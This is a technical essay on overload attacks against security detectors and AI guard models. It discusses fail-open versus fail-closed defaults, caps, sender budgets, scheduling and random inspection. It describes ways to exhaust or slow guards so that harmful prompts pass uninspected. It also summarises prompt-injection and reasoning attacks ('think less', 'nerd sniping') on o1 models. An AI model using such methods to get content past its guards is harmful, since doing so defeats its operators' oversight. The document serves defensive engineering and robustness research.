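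The API7 gateway also treats a guard service that throttles it (refuses calls above a quota) as a failed check. Many operators rent guard models from another company, so an attacker might exhaust the quota long before any processor is busy. When the gateway fails closed, it includes the reason, such as a timeout, in its refusal. This helps honest developers, but it also lets attackers learn that the guard is overloaded, and Paxson wanted attackers to be unsure of that.

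### The Cloudflare outage of November 2025

Cloudflare's outage on 18 November 2025 shows what can happen when nobody has chosen a failure mode in advance. A database change, not an attack, had made the file that lists the bot-scoring model's features too long. According to Cloudflare's report, the software had reserved memory for 200 features, well above the 60 or so in use, and had no way to handle a longer list.

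Cloudflare was moving customers from an old proxy, the program that passes traffic between visitors and sites, to a new one. The new proxy returned error pages, which ThousandEyes (2025), an outside monitor of internet services, recorded when the module tried to evaluate requests. The old proxy kept passing traffic but gave it a bot score of zero. Cloudflare unintentionally had one version that failed closed for all traffic that needed the module and another that left the outcome to each customer's rules.

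The symptoms looked like an attack. The network kept recovering and failing again, because the system rebuilt the bot file from a database every five minutes and the result was good or bad depending on which part of the database it used. Cloudflare's status page, which runs on other companies' machines, happened to go down at the same time. At 13:05 engineers switched two internal services to the old proxy, because its failure did less damage. They were not confident that the bot file was the cause until 13:37, more than two hours after the first errors.

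The company's other services failed in different ways. The email filter lost a source of data on senders' reputations and kept running with lower accuracy, without critical effects on customers. The login service refused most new logins, so nobody entered a protected application without a check. Turnstile, which tests whether a visitor is human, stopped loading, so many customers could not reach the dashboard to change their settings. A detector that fails closed can lock out the people who would repair it if they have to pass its check to reach the controls.

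Cloudflare concluded in *Code Orange* (2025), published a month later, that when the bot module failed, "we should not have dropped traffic by default". The proxy should have passed requests with an acceptable score, and the module should have fallen back on validated default settings instead of crashing. By then a change to another security tool had caused a second outage, which affected 28% of the applications behind Cloudflare's network for about 25 minutes. Cloudflare promised to review and test the failure modes of every system that handles traffic.

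Passing requests would have spared visitors the error pages, but it would also have admitted bots to every site that relied on the module. The post doesn't discuss that harm. It was probably small compared with the outage because few bot operators, unlike an attacker who causes such a failure, could have known in advance that the module would fail.

### Which default is right

The argument for failing open is that attacks are rare, so an uninspected request is usually harmless, while refusing a customer is a certain loss. Acteon's documentation justifies failing closed by what an operator expects from a guard: "the check didn't run, so the action should be blocked". Someone who has turned on a guard has already decided that unchecked actions are unacceptable, and a guard that fails open under load gives the least protection during the most determined attacks.

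A small calculation shows where the two sides part. Let H be the cost of letting a harmful request through and B the cost of refusing a legitimate one. Failing open is cheaper as long as

harmful requests / legitimate requests < B/H.

Suppose H is 1,000 times B. On an ordinary day, with one harmful request for every 10,000 legitimate ones, letting uninspected requests through does a tenth as much damage as refusing them. During the attack on the example detector, suppose 50 of the attacker's 11,000 requests per second are harmful and the rest are filler. There is then one harmful request for every 180 legitimate ones, and letting uninspected requests through does more than five times as much damage as refusing them.

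The right choice between failing open and failing closed therefore depends on whether the failure is an accident. Cloudflare's failure was an accident, so the ordinary ratio applied and its preference for passing traffic is sensible. An overload attack raises the ratio just when the detector fails. Paxson's warning against treating a traffic spike and a break-in as independent applies here too. If an operator sets the failure mode from ordinary traffic figures, the detector will fail open too often.

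The harm from failing open or closed also differs between detectors. If letting in one price-copying bot does no more harm than losing one customer, failing open does less harm overall until bots outnumber people, even during an attack. If a single harmful request can empty an account, failing closed may do less harm even when there is no attack. Google Cloud lets customers choose, recommending fail closed where security or integrity comes first and fail open where availability does.

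*Implementing AI Guardrails*, an undated guide by Bhavsar from the software company Splunk, applies this to individual checks. It recommends that a check that removes personal data fail closed and one that adjusts a reply's tone fail open. Its advice on overload is less clear. It recommends failing closed when a safety check times out, but failing open, with urgent alerts to staff, when a check exceeds its 200-millisecond budget. An overload causes both events, and an operator who follows the second rule for a safety check lets unchecked content through, which the first rule was meant to prevent. The risk-dependent position works only if the operator sorts checks by the harm they prevent and applies that sorting to slow verdicts as well as missing ones.

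Operators can also choose different failure modes for prompts and replies. In API7's gateway, a guard that calls an outside service has a separate failure setting for each. A chatbot could accept an unchecked prompt but withhold an unchecked reply, which protects the user from harmful output, although the model has already used computing time to generate it. If both checks call the same guard service, a single flood of requests disables both, so the chatbot withholds every reply and in effect fails closed.

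## Limiting and ordering the inspection work

A detector that rarely runs out of capacity will not often enter its failure mode. Adding machines raises capacity, but only after a delay. The other defences change how the detector uses its existing capacity. Some limit the work that one input or sender can cause, and others set the order in which the detector inspects inputs.

### Caps on a single input

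If the example detector were the earlier guard model that usually writes 300 tokens but has a limit almost 14 times as high, about 73 prompts per second that reach the limit would use up its headroom at the peak. If the operator lowered the limit to 900 tokens, each prompt could make the model write at most three times as many tokens as usual, and the attacker would need 333 prompts per second.

A cap saves work only if it takes effect before the detector does the work. In their survey of latency attacks, Gu and colleagues distinguish admission caps, which limit the work entering an expensive stage, from emission caps, which limit only the results leaving it. For example, software that finds objects in images first proposes many overlapping boxes, then compares them with each other to remove duplicates. Comparing 10,000 boxes can take up to 50 million comparisons. Keeping only the best 500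 boxes before this stage reduces that to at most about 125,000, whereas keeping the best 500 afterward shortens the output but saves no comparisons.

A time limit reduces the processor's work only if it also cancels the computation. If a gateway stops waiting for a guard model after 200 milliseconds but the model keeps running, the user gets an answer on time but the processor still does all the work. On a processor that handles requests in batches, cancelling one request may free little capacity until the whole batch finishes.

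When an input reaches its cap, the detector has no verdict. If the system then fails open, an attacker who can make the guard write at length about a harmful prompt can reliably get that prompt past it, without flooding the system with requests. If the system fails closed, it refuses some legitimate inputs because they were long or difficult.

*Escalate or Close* (2026) gives figures for this trade-off in a two-stage detector for web requests. If the fast model escalates 5% of ordinary requests, a slow stage that handles 10 per second reaches capacity at about 200 ordinary requests per second. One fast model, Clef, escalated 97% of harmless requests padded with about 3,000 characters of opaque parameters, so about 10 padded requests per second would fill the slow stage. Refusing requests of that length would stop the attack, but it would also block 7.0% of the distinct requests in the recorded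 traffic.

Switching to another fast model replaces one weakness with another. A simpler model, based on short sequences of text, escalated at most 5% of the padded requests, but it escalated 33.5% of harmless requests that resemble attacks, compared with 8.2% for Clef. About 30 of these harmless requests per second would fill the same slow stage.

### Caps in a video tracker

The most detailed measurements of admission caps come from video object-tracking software for self-driving cars. A detector draws boxes around the objects in each frame, and a tracker matches the boxes to its tracks, which are stored records of the objects it is already following. Because the tracker compares tracks with boxes, its work grows with the number of tracks multiplied by the number of boxes.

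The SlowTrack attack makes the detector report objects that aren't there. A cap on boxes per frame doesn't stop it, because the tracker keeps each phantom object for several frames. If the detector may report five boxes per frame and the tracker keeps an unmatched track for four frames, five phantom boxes per frame can sustain about 20 tracks. The tracker then makes about 100 comparisons per frame, compared with four for an ordinary scene with two pedestrians.

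*TrackShield* (Gu, Singh-Smith and colleagues, 2026) caps the number of tracks and boxes just before the comparisons. It sets each cap slightly above the 99th percentile of the counts measured at that stage in ordinary video. A separate part of the defence limits new tracks and deletes doubtful ones when the number of tracks grows unusually. The team ran the software on a small vehicle computer and counted frames that took longer than 50 milliseconds.

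| Video and defence | Average tracks stored | Average tracking time | 99th-percentile time for the whole frame | Frames over 50 ms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, no defence | 20.5 | 3.3 ms | 41.4 ms | 0% |
| Attack, no defence | 1,678 | 139.9 ms | 190.9 ms | 100% |
| Attack, limiting and deleting tracks only | 365 | 44.2 ms | 94.6 ms | 100% |
| Attack, caps only | 490 | 12.6 ms | 58.4 ms | 79.6% |
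| Attack, full defence | 1.8 | 6.3 ms | 48.8 ms | 0.7% |

The caps alone removed most of the delay, but most frames still missed the deadline. Tracks that the caps excluded from the comparisons stayed in memory, and their number grew throughout the measurement. Deleting tracks solved that problem.

On ordinary video, the defence lowered a standard accuracy score from 57.6 to 56.5 out of 100, and at least one cap took effect on 11% of the frames. The check for unusual growth can do more harm than the caps. With a more sensitive threshold, it intervened on almost every ordinary frame, and the score fell to 17.4.

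The result under attack is less encouraging. Of the 12,075 true object positions in the test video, the attacked tracker missed 8,263 without a defence and 12,047 with the full defence. The defended software met its deadline but tracked almost no real objects. Gu and colleagues argue that a prompt, poor answer still lets a car's other systems react, which is reasonable for a car. But a security detector that misses nearly everything lets Paxson's attacker go undetected, which was the purpose of the overload, even if it answers on time.

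### Budgets for each sender

A cap on each input doesn't limit an attacker who sends many inputs, so operators also limit each sender. Attackers get around such limits by pretending to be many senders, which security researchers call a Sybil attack.

In the GateDrain study, whose attack sends images from a small network to a large one, Gu and colleagues also tested a defence against this, called Bounded Escalation. It doesn't try to recognise altered images. It counts requests after the small network has decided to escalate them, because a limit on all requests says little about how many will reach the large network. It has four parts:

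- Each sender has a budget of five escalations, which refills at 0.69 per second. That is one and a half times what an honest client uses on average.
- The large network's queue has 64 places, and clients who haven't logged in may join only while fewer than 32 are taken.
- Whenever the large network becomes free, it serves waiting clients who have logged in first.
- As an option, all clients who haven't logged in share one more budget of 20 escalations, which refills at 14.95 per second.

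A client whose escalation the system refuses gets the small network's answer, which already exists.

The team simulated 25 honest clients, 12 of whom had logged in, and 25 attackers who had not. Each honest client sent one request per second and escalated 46% of its requests. The attackers together caused 25 escalations per second, which brought the total to the large network's capacity of 36.5 per second. The attackers used either 25 identities or 250 fake ones. The last three columns of the table cover the attack with 250.

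| Defence | Logged-in clients, 25 attacking identities | Logged-in clients, 250 identities | All honest clients, 250 identities | Honest requests refused, not logged in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,736 ms | 1,738 ms | 1,738 ms | 0.8% |
| Budget per sender | 252 ms | 1,730 ms | 1,729 ms | 1.8% |
| Reserved places in the queue | 886 ms | 886 ms | 878 ms | 1.9% |
| Logged-in clients first | 77 ms | 77 ms | 5,262 ms | 0.8% |
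| First three parts together | 75 ms | 77 ms | 1,600 ms | 2.8% |
| All four parts | 72 ms | 72 ms | 85 ms | 52.1% |

The delays are 99th percentiles and cover only the escalated requests that the system accepted. The per-sender budget fails against 250 identities because each identity escalates only 0.1 requests per second, far below its allowance. Serving logged-in clients first protects them almost completely, but it triples the delay for honest clients as a whole because clients who are not logged in must wait.

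Adding the shared budget cut the 99th-percentile delay for honest clients from 1,600 to 85 milliseconds, but it raised the refusal rate for honest requests from clients who had not logged in from 2.8% to 52.1%. The 13 honest clients who had not logged in caused about 6 escalations per second and the attackers caused 25, for a total of 31 against a budget of about 15. The budget applied to both groups alike, so about half of each group's escalations were refused. The attackers still took up 59% of the requests the large network served. If they doubled their traffic, the refusal rate would rise to about 73% by the same calculation.

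Because refused clients get the small network's answer, the estimated accuracy for all honest clients fell from 89.7% with no defence to 85.5% with all four parts. With a more generous budget that refilled at 32 per second, the system refused only 3% of these honest requests, but the 99th-percentile delay rose to 1,549 milliseconds.

A shared budget with an ordinary first-come queue did nearly as well, at 94 milliseconds and 52% refused. The other parts matter when the operator sets the shared budget too high. With the budget at 32 per second, logged-in clients waited 1,623 milliseconds with the shared budget alone and 76 with all four parts. When attackers who knew the rules used up to 2,500 identities or timed their bursts to exploit the refills, the 99th-percentile delay for logged-in clients stayed below 90 milliseconds, and the attackers never got more than 59% of the large network's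 work.

These results come from a simulated queue behind an image classifier and assume that attackers have no stolen logins. In a security detector, refusing escalations could also let attacks through. In the earlier two-stage example, 1,800 requests per second escalate to a stage that can inspect 450. A budget of 450 keeps the queue short but leaves three-quarters of the uncertain requests to the fast model alone. An attacker could use the flood to keep a harmful request that the fast model is unsure about from reaching the slow one.

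### Choosing what to skip

When a network monitor falls behind, the operating system drops packets without regard to their content. Paxson's Bro could discard traffic deliberately, but the operator had to choose what to discard. Dreger and colleagues later added sets of filters that Bro switched on as the load rose, in an order the operator fixed beforehand.

Wenke Lee and colleagues proposed in 2002 that a detector should change its configuration as conditions change while it runs. For a learned detector, that could mean leaving out the features that take longest to compute or switching to a smaller model. Such a change affects every request. An attacker who knows which checks the detector drops first can overload it and then use an attack that only those checks would catch.

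*Improving the Accuracy of Network Intrusion Detection Systems Under Load* (Papadogiannakis, Polychronakis and Markatos, 2010) proposes keeping every rule but skipping the later packets of long connections. In traffic from an educational network, 90% of Snort's alerts came from the first 30 packets of a connection, and only 3% came after the hundredth. Long connections are mostly file transfers and streaming, which make up much of the traffic and seldom contain attacks. The opening packets also matter because about half of Snort's 9,276 rules apply only to connections it has seen open properly, so losing one opening packet disables those rules for the whole connection.

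A modified version of Snort measures its own load at regular intervals. If the processor is more than 95% busy and falling behind, or if the operating system has dropped packets, Snort lowers the number of packets it inspects per connection. When the load falls below 80%, it raises the number again.

To test this, they replayed an hour of the recorded traffic, more than 40 gigabytes, at up to 900 megabits per second. They had added 120 recordings of real attacks, which account for 276 of the 2,252 alerts that Snort raises when it has enough time.

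| Traffic speed | Packets lost, ordinary Snort | Alerts raised, ordinary Snort | Alerts raised, selective discarding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 Mbit/s | 15% | 82% | 99.2% |
| 900 Mbit/s | 46% | about half | 96.3% |

The modified version raised all 276 alerts from the added attacks at every speed, while ordinary Snort raised 55% of them at 900 megabits per second. The modified version inspected fewer packets but still raised every alert because it selected which packets to drop. Even at the highest speed, the cut-off affected only 0.42% of connections.

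The added attacks suited the method because Snort could detect all of them within the first 20 packets of a connection. An attacker who knows about the cut-off can send harmless requests first and the attack later on the same connection. Papadogiannakis and colleagues accept that this may work for web traffic, which allows many requests per connection. They point out that many other services close the connection after each exchange, and that a long run of repeated requests is itself detectable. They also compare this evasion with the alternative, in which an attacker repeats the attack against an overloaded monitor until one attempt goes undetected.

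Varying the cut-off would distort a learned detector's features much as packet loss does. The operator could train a separate model for each of several cut-offs and switch between the models.

### Serving the cheapest bytes first

A cap on inspection work makes a detector refuse hard inputs even when it has time for them. *SurgeProtector* (Atre, Sadok and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with a detector that puts out-of-order packets back in sequence by searching a list, which an attacker can make very long. Limiting the list to four packets stops the attack, but the detector then resets legitimate connections whose packets arrive badly out of order, even when traffic is light.

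SurgeProtector changes the order of work instead. It divides the time each packet will take by the packet's size and serves the packets with the lowest ratio first. The detector still gets to every packet when the load is below capacity, but when the load is above capacity, it never reaches the packets that need the most work per byte.

Atre and colleagues measure the damage by the *displacement factor*, the amount of innocent traffic the detector loses divided by the amount of traffic the attacker sends. Earlier research had found attacks with a factor of 8 on text matching and 12,000 on a software network switch. Atre and colleagues prove that with their ordering the factor can't exceed 1, however slow the worst inputs are.

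The bound holds because the detector serves packets in increasing order of work per byte. An attacker's packet that needs z microseconds per byte can displace only innocent packets that need at least z per byte. If the attacker's packet has s bytes, it uses z × s microseconds, in which the detector could have processed at most s bytes of those innocent packets. The attacker therefore displaces at most one innocent byte for each byte sent.

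Serving packets in order of arrival does not limit how much innocent traffic an attacker can displace per bit sent. Giving each sender an equal share does not limit it either, because an attacker can forge many sender addresses. In simulations of Pigasus, an intrusion detector built for 100-gigabit links, an attacker could displace about 300 innocent bits for every bit sent. With the SurgeProtector scheduler, the attacker could displace at most 0.4 innocent bits per bit sent, and the detector lost 90% to 99% less innocent traffic under a worst-case attack.

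The proof assumes that each packet's processing time is known in advance. *Robust Heuristics* (Chiang, Atre and Sadok, 2022) considers detectors that have to estimate it. If the estimates put the packets in the right order by work per byte, the bound of 1 still holds, even if every estimate is far too low. If the detector can only sort packets into classes of processing time, each spanning a factor of k, the bound becomes k. If a very slow packet is estimated to be very fast, there is no bound.

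Pausing any packet that overruns its estimate and requeuing it with a doubled estimate doesn't restore the bound. An attacker can make the detector start many innocent packets and never finish them, which wastes the time it spent on them. Chiang and colleagues show that the factor can then reach ρ/(1 − ρ), where ρ is the share of capacity that legitimate traffic uses. For the example detector, that is 0.67 in the quiet hours and 9 at the peak.

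How much this helps a learned detector depends on the model. A classifier that makes one pass over a text takes a predictable time, so its work should be easy to estimate. The amount of work a guard model does when it writes out its reasoning isn't known until it finishes. The bound is also measured in bytes, and prompts are small. If an ordinary prompt is 2 kilobytes, the example detector's spare capacity of 1,000 requests per second at the peak is only 16 megabits per second of traffic.

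The bound covers innocent traffic but not missed attacks. An attacker could exploit the ordering by flooding the detector with packets that need little work per byte, then sending the real attack in a form that needs a lot, so that the detector reaches it last. The attack could then get through uninspected if the system fails open, but not if it blocks everything the detector fails to inspect.

Network operators use a similar idea against floods. APNIC's *ACC-Turbo mitigates pulse-wave DDoS attacks using programmable switches* (2022) describes switches that group traffic as it arrives and give suspect groups low priority instead of dropping them. Low priority has no effect until the link is congested, so operators can leave the system on permanently, and suspecting legitimate traffic by mistake does little harm at quiet times.

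### Random inspection

If a detector follows a fixed rule about what to inspect first, an attacker can work out what it inspects last. Skipping requests at random avoids this, and an operator can refine the method by inspecting a larger share of the requests where a miss would do more harm.

Suppose that during the flood of 20,000 requests per second, half are payments and half are logins, and the detector can inspect only half of all requests. The attacker gains $300 from a harmful payment that gets through and $100 from a harmful login. The detector catches 95% of the harmful requests it inspects. If it inspects half of each kind, an attacker who tries a payment gains $157.50 on average. If it inspects all the payments and no logins, the attacker switches to logins and gains $100. If it inspects 78% of the payments and 22% of the logins, the attacker gains about $79 on average from either,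 and any other split lets the attacker gain more. Game theorists call such problems inspection games, and the best solution usually gives the attacker the same average gain from each target.

The attacker can respond by changing the mix of requests. If filler raises payments to 15,000 of the 20,000 requests per second, the detector can inspect at most two-thirds of them. Its best policy is then to inspect that many payments and no logins, and the attacker gains $110 per attempt. The operator also has to estimate what each kind of attack is worth, and those estimates are often rough. Because the gains are per attempt, someone who can try a hundred times from throwaway accounts will get through.

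The detector has to make a new random choice of which traffic to inspect for each attempt. Inspecting all or none of a sender's traffic preserves whole connections, which helps detection, but an attacker who finds an uninspected address can keep using it.

### Inspecting later

A system that lets requests through uninspected can record them and inspect them when the load falls. After a minute of the flood of 20,000 requests per second, the example detector would need ten minutes to catch up. Clearing a queue of held requests would take just as long, but customers would have to wait while it cleared.

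Recording all traffic on a full 10-gigabit link takes about 4.5 terabytes of storage an hour. Papadogiannakis and colleagues describe Time Machine, a recorder that saves space by storing only the first part of each connection. The operator sets the limit for each class of traffic, and an attacker can escape the recorder too by padding the start of a connection past that limit. A related technique, selective packet paging, moves some of the packets waiting for a monitor from memory to disk, and the monitor reads them back once it has caught up.

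A late verdict helps little unless someone can still undo the harm. A bank may be able to stop a payment ten minutes after a customer orders it, and a chatbot company can close an account. But once an intruder has copied a company's data, a later alert does little except warn the company about the next attempt.

### Charging the sender

Proof of work makes the sender do more computation for each request. The server sets a puzzle, such as finding a number that produces a certain pattern when combined with the request and hashed. The sender has to try many numbers, while the server checks the answer with a single calculation.

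If the puzzle takes a tenth of a second on one processor core, a legitimate customer will hardly notice it, but an attacker will need 1,100 cores to send the 11,000 requests per second in the earlier example. That would stop someone with one laptop, but not someone who controls 300 hijacked computers with four cores each.

Raising the difficulty of proof-of-work puzzles mostly hurts legitimate users with slow devices. If a cheap phone is ten times slower than an ordinary computer, its owner already waits a second, while an attacker with graphics processors can solve many kinds of puzzle much faster than either device. Setting the same difficulty for every request also fails against inputs that need 14 times the usual work. The server would have to estimate that work in advance and set the difficulty to match. A passive monitor can't use proof of work because it never communicates with the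 senders.

### Capped stages in an uncapped pipeline

A cap on one stage of a detector doesn't limit the work done in the others. Gu and colleagues added TrackShield's caps to a second video tracker, which also runs a neural network on every box to recognise the object's appearance. The attack raised the tracking time from 0.109 seconds per frame to 26.65 seconds without the caps and 10.94 seconds with them. The appearance network, which processes every box before the caps apply, took 10.85 of those 10.94 seconds. These are averages from a single run, but the gap is too large for chance variation to matter.

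An operator could put a cap in front of the appearance network as well. *TrackFlood* (2026) tests one between the box-finding model and the tracker. With at most 10 boxes per frame, the whole system's slowdown fell from 8% to 1%, but only about 42% of the boxes got through. The study adds a separate cap for each region of the image, because phantom boxes scattered across it could fill the overall limit.

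Even if every stage has a time cap, the total can exceed the deadline. The detector in the earlier example usually takes 40 milliseconds and has a deadline of 100. If each stage could run for up to three times its usual time, a single request could take 120 milliseconds.

Caps multiply when one stage determines how often the next one runs. Suppose a malware scanner unpacks at most 1,000 files from an archive and spends at most 50 milliseconds on each. Together, these modest limits allow 50 seconds of work for one archive. Caps on a single request also don't limit what builds up between requests. For example, TrackShield's caps excluded some tracks but left them in memory. Enforcing a cap also takes work. TrackShield sorts all the candidates before it discards the surplus, so the sorting time still grows with the size of the flood.

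One remedy for the first two problems is to give each request a single time budget for the whole pipeline, from which every stage subtracts the time it uses. The scanner would then stop after, say, 100 milliseconds, however many files were left. But the order of the stages and files would determine what goes unchecked. An attacker can make unpacking slow enough to use up the budget before the most accurate model runs, or put the harmful file last in the archive.

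## Choosing and testing a detector for hostile load

An operator who hasn't yet settled on a model needs a way to compare candidates under attack. For a detector that skips requests at random once it reaches capacity, the effective detection rate is

d × min(1, C/L),

where d is the share of harmful requests the model catches among those it inspects, C is its capacity and L is the total load. Below capacity, the rate is simply d.

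### When the less accurate model catches more

Suppose model A is the example detector, which catches 95% of harmful requests and can inspect 10,000 requests per second. Model B catches only 85% but can inspect 50,000. Legitimate users send 9,000 requests per second at peak.

| Total load per second | Attack traffic at the peak | Model A catches | Model B catches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9,000 | 0 | 95% | 85% |
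| 11,200 | 2,200 | 85% | 85% |
| 20,000 | 11,000 | 47.5% | 85% |
| 50,000 | 41,000 | 19% | 85% |
| 100,000 | 91,000 | 9.5% | 42.5% |

The ranking reverses at 10,000 × 95/85, or about 11,200 requests per second. An attacker can therefore make the more accurate model the worse choice by adding about 2,200 requests per second at the peak, or about 7,200 in the quiet hours.

The more accurate model keeps its lead only up to a load equal to its capacity C multiplied by the ratio of its detection rate to the other model's. If B caught only 60%, it would still overtake A at about 15,800 requests per second. Above 50,000, both models are overloaded and their ranking depends only on the product of d and C, which at B's actual detection rate is 4.5 times A's.

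B's advantage also depends on when the harmful requests arrive. On an ordinary day A misses 5% of them and B misses 15%. If floods bring the load to 20,000, B catches more overall only if at least 21% of the year's harmful requests arrive during the floods. An overload attacker sends every harmful request during the flood, but most fraudsters don't cause floods, so A might well be the better model for a bank that has never seen an overload attack.

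The formula assumes that every request takes the same amount of work. If the attacker has inputs that take A ten times the usual work, about 220 of them per second reverse the ranking. The formula also ignores false alarms, which B may raise more often than A, and the spare capacity A needs to deliver its verdicts on time. Nor does it account for an attacker who has found a prompt that B always misses and so doesn't need a flood.

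C also depends on the hardware that runs the model. An operator who can afford five copies of A matches B's capacity and keeps A's higher detection rate. A fair comparison therefore uses the same budget for both models.

The value of d may be wrong. The random forest in *Passive Hybrid Network-Based Intrusion Detection System (Hybrid-NIDS) Combining Suricata and Random Forest* scored well on held-out data from its own dataset but raised almost no alerts in live laboratory sessions. Suricata, the rule-based half of the system, did most of the useful detecting there. The ranking of detectors also changes with the data. *Expectations Versus Reality* (2024) compared published intrusion detectors on several datasets and found that a deep neural network had the best average score, but another detector, HELAD, did best on one set of traffic from household devices. It also reports that the difficulty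 of getting published detectors to run made it hard to recommend one.

### Measurements of guard models and network detectors

*Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency*, an undated article by the AI benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, compares the accuracy and speed of guard models. Artificial Analysis worked in partnership with NVIDIA, which makes the processors used in the test and several of the tested models, but says it conducted the analysis independently. The comparison covers specialist guards such as Qwen3Guard and Llama Guard, a moderation service from OpenAI, and two general-purpose models prompted to act as guards.

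Each model judged the same 7,232 prompts from three public collections. The main score is F1, which combines recall (the share of unsafe prompts the model catches) with precision (the share of flagged prompts that are unsafe). A guard with 95% recall and 80% precision has the same F1 (0.87) as one with 80% recall and 95% precision, but the second lets through four times as many unsafe prompts. Only recall corresponds to d in the formula, and Artificial Analysis reports it separately.

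The speed test sent each model 450 of the prompts, one at a time, and recorded the average time to a complete verdict. That average shows how long a single user waits on an idle machine, but it is a poor guide to capacity because batching may help some guard models much more than others. The prompts were ordinary and each model's output length was capped, so the averages don't show how slow a crafted prompt could make a guard. The OpenAI service ran on OpenAI's own machines, so its times aren't directly comparable with the others.

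Three of the guards, one from IBM and two from NVIDIA, appear both with and without written-out reasoning. An operator can compare the two versions of each to see whether reasoning improves accuracy and how much delay it adds. Artificial Analysis says its article is not a full benchmark, and lists throughput among the things future comparisons should report.

The bottleneck in a network detector may lie outside the model. *Practical Performance of a Distributed Processing Framework for Machine-Learning-based NIDS* (2024) tested several classifiers in one system and found that a suitable choice of algorithm lowered the load without hurting detection. Its analysis of processor use also identified three other programs as possible bottlenecks, namely Zeek (formerly Bro), which turns packets into records, Logstash, which moves the records, and Elasticsearch, which stores them. In such a system,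 a faster model might not raise C. The study left deep-learning classifiers and some tests above 9 gigabits per second for future work.

*Performance Evaluation in High-Speed Networks by the Example of Intrusion Detection* (2018) stress-tested two software detectors at different traffic speeds and with different numbers of attacks per minute. Both detectors depended heavily on processor speed and needed comparatively little memory. Bandwidth had little effect on their precision, and the paper advises administrators to consider how much attack traffic they expect. A capacity figure measured on harmless traffic may therefore be too high for attack traffic.

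### What research papers leave out

The formula needs two numbers, and papers on learned intrusion detection usually report only d. Apruzzese, Laskov and Schneider (2023), in *SoK*, wrote that the value of machine learning for network intrusion detection depends on many factors that the literature often neglects, such as hardware, and concluded that existing research hardly allows anyone to estimate it. To show what a fuller assessment would involve, they re-tested existing methods in hundreds of configurations, under several kinds of attack and on four hardware platforms, and checked their claims with security practitioners.

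*The Missing Link in Network Intrusion Detection* (Dietz, Mühlhauser and colleagues, 2024) reviews 166 papers from 2018 to 2023, and two people assessed each one.

- 43% didn't specify the hardware.
- 23% needed special hardware, such as a graphics processor or a cluster of machines.
- 57% didn't report a false-positive rate, and another 30% reported one above 1%.
- 79% provided neither code nor an outline of it.
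- 61% described no limitations.

The reviewers chose the 1% threshold themselves and call it arbitrary. On the example detector, it would mean 90 false alarms per second at the peak. None of the review's 17 criteria covers whether a paper measured throughput or packet loss. The review reports how often a reader can't tell what machine a detector ran on, but not how many papers tested a detector under load.

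Husák, Manoj and Kumar address that question without giving counts in *Machine Learning in Intrusion Detection* (2024), writing that the literature avoids computational performance, with a few exceptions. Papers that do measure speed typically report training time and the time to process a test dataset in one batch. Neither figure shows how many packets or connections per second the finished system could handle, which depends on many implementation decisions. Processing a test dataset also leaves out the work of capturing packets and computing features, so a throughput figure for the model alone can be far too high for the whole system, as it was for ML Defender.

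Husák and colleagues also searched the code-sharing site GitHub for learned intrusion detectors. The vast majority of the projects could only process stored datasets. The main exception they found was Slips, from the Czech Technical University in Prague, which can read live traffic.

Published detectors usually score well above 90%, and two rival methods may differ by as little as 0.1%. Husák and colleagues suggest treating most of these models as roughly equivalent until someone compares them on live networks and takes their other drawbacks into account. The formula supports the same conclusion. If one model catches 95.1% of attacks and can handle 10,000 requests per second, while another catches 95% and has a higher capacity, the first loses its lead once the load exceeds its capacity by about 10 requests per second.

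Munaiah, Meneely and colleagues (2016), in *Are Intrusion Detection Studies Evaluated Consistently?*, identified 22 measures used to evaluate intrusion detection, including throughput, processor load and memory. They read a sample of 495 papers, of which 159 were relevant, and found that authors rarely considered trade-offs between measures. Evaluation had improved only marginally over time.

Some of this criticism would be fairer to products than to academic papers. Dietz and colleagues concede that researchers don't design software for the market, and that restricting them to what companies can run today might hold back new ideas. A paper's accuracy results can be correct even if it reports nothing else. The criticism is fair when a paper calls its detector practical or real-time without giving a throughput figure, because readers can't check the claim and operators can't work out how much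 traffic would overload the detector.

### Robustness can use up capacity

Some defences against wrong verdicts make the detector do more work on every input. For example, randomised smoothing, developed for image classifiers, adds different random noise to many copies of an input, classifies them all and returns the most common answer. A small change that fools the model on the exact input often fails on most of the noisy copies.

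Suppose the model gives the right verdict on 70% of the noisy copies of some harmful input. A majority vote over 11 copies catches the input 92% of the time, and a vote over 101 copies catches it more than 99.9% of the time. But at 11 copies per request, the example detector's 10,000 inspections per second cover only about 900 requests per second. At the peak, even with no attacker present, it would skip nine requests in ten, and its effective detection rate on this input would be about 9%. Batching the copies would recover some of the lost throughput.

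Reasoning models make a similar exchange possible with text. In the OpenAI study *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) tested two of the company's early reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini. They varied how much computation the models spent on reasoning before answering, but did not train the models against the attacks or tell them what kind to expect.

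In the simplest tasks, a model had to solve an arithmetic problem and ignore a marked passage that the attacker controlled. The attacker tried to make it answer 42, the correct answer plus one, or seven times the correct answer. Some attacks filled the passage with examples of the wrong behaviour. In others, a second language model had up to 25 attempts to find an attack, using its earlier failures to improve. More elaborate attacks raised the success rate, but for any fixed amount of attacker effort the rate fell towards zero as the target model reasoned longer. Attacks that hid instructions on web pages followed the same pattern in most settings.

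Forty human testers also attacked o1-preview at five levels of reasoning, without knowing which level they faced. A successful attack took an average of 11.0 attempts at the lowest level, about 16 at the three middle levels and 22.6 at the highest. Prompts that had worked at other levels succeeded 36% of the time at the lowest level and 19% at the highest. Each level's average comes from 20 successful prompts, so the difference between the lowest and highest levels is more informative than the order of the middle three.

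More reasoning did little when the attacker could reword requests for harmful information, and the attacker succeeded within a few attempts at every level of reasoning. Zaremba and colleagues attribute this to unclear rules, since answering might not break the model's policy once the attacker had removed the obvious ill intent. A guard model that enforces a vague policy has the same problem, and longer reasoning wouldn't clarify the policy.

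Two attacks target the reasoning itself. A "think less" prompt persuades the model to answer quickly, and it worked much better on o1-mini than on o1-preview. "Nerd sniping" draws the model into long, unproductive reasoning. At all but the lowest reasoning level, attacks succeeded more often on the 5% of inputs that used the most computation than on typical inputs. An input that makes a guard reason for unusually long may therefore both use up capacity and be more likely to get a wrong verdict. If so, cutting off very long reasoning loses less accuracy than the average results suggest, and a guard could treat extreme length as a warning sign.

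Later work found limits to the main result. In *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, Wu and Xiang (2025) found that smaller open models also became more robust when forced to reason longer, but when the attacker could see the reasoning steps, more reasoning consistently made the models easier to attack. They add that hiding the steps isn't always enough, because attackers may extract them or exploit models that call tools while they reason. An operator of a reasoning guard should therefore keep its reasoning out of refusal messages.

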